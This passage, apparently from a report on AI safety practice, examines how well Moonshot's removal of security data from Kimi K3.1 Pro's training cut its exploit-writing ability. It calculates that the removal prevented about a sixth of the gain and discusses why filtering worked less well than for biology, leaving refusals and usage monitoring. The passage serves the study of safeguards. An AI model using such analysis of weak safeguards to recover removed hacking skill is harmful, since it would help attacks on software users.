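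The effect was modest. As Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The removal therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement:

$$\frac{90.5-81}{90.5-33.3}\approx 17\%$$

In a demanding test that Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. Maier adds that Moonshot removed security data from mid-training (a stage between pretraining and chat training) and reinforcement learning, but kept general coding tasks.

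Two differences may explain why filtering did so much less here than in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model started with whatever K3 had learned. Hacking also draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Detailed facts about viruses are probably easier to separate from the rest of biology than exploit writing is from coding. A developer who wants to limit hacking ability may therefore have to rely more on refusals and on monitoring how people use the model, which is hard once the weights are public.

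Moonshot's comparison is still a useful example for developers' reports, because it gives the score with and without the safety measure. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published useful results that track the effects of training on documents through later stages. None of these results covers edits, unlearning and refusals in the same model. A developer that combines all three could publish a table like the one in the worked example, including the failed repairs and the compressed version's scores.
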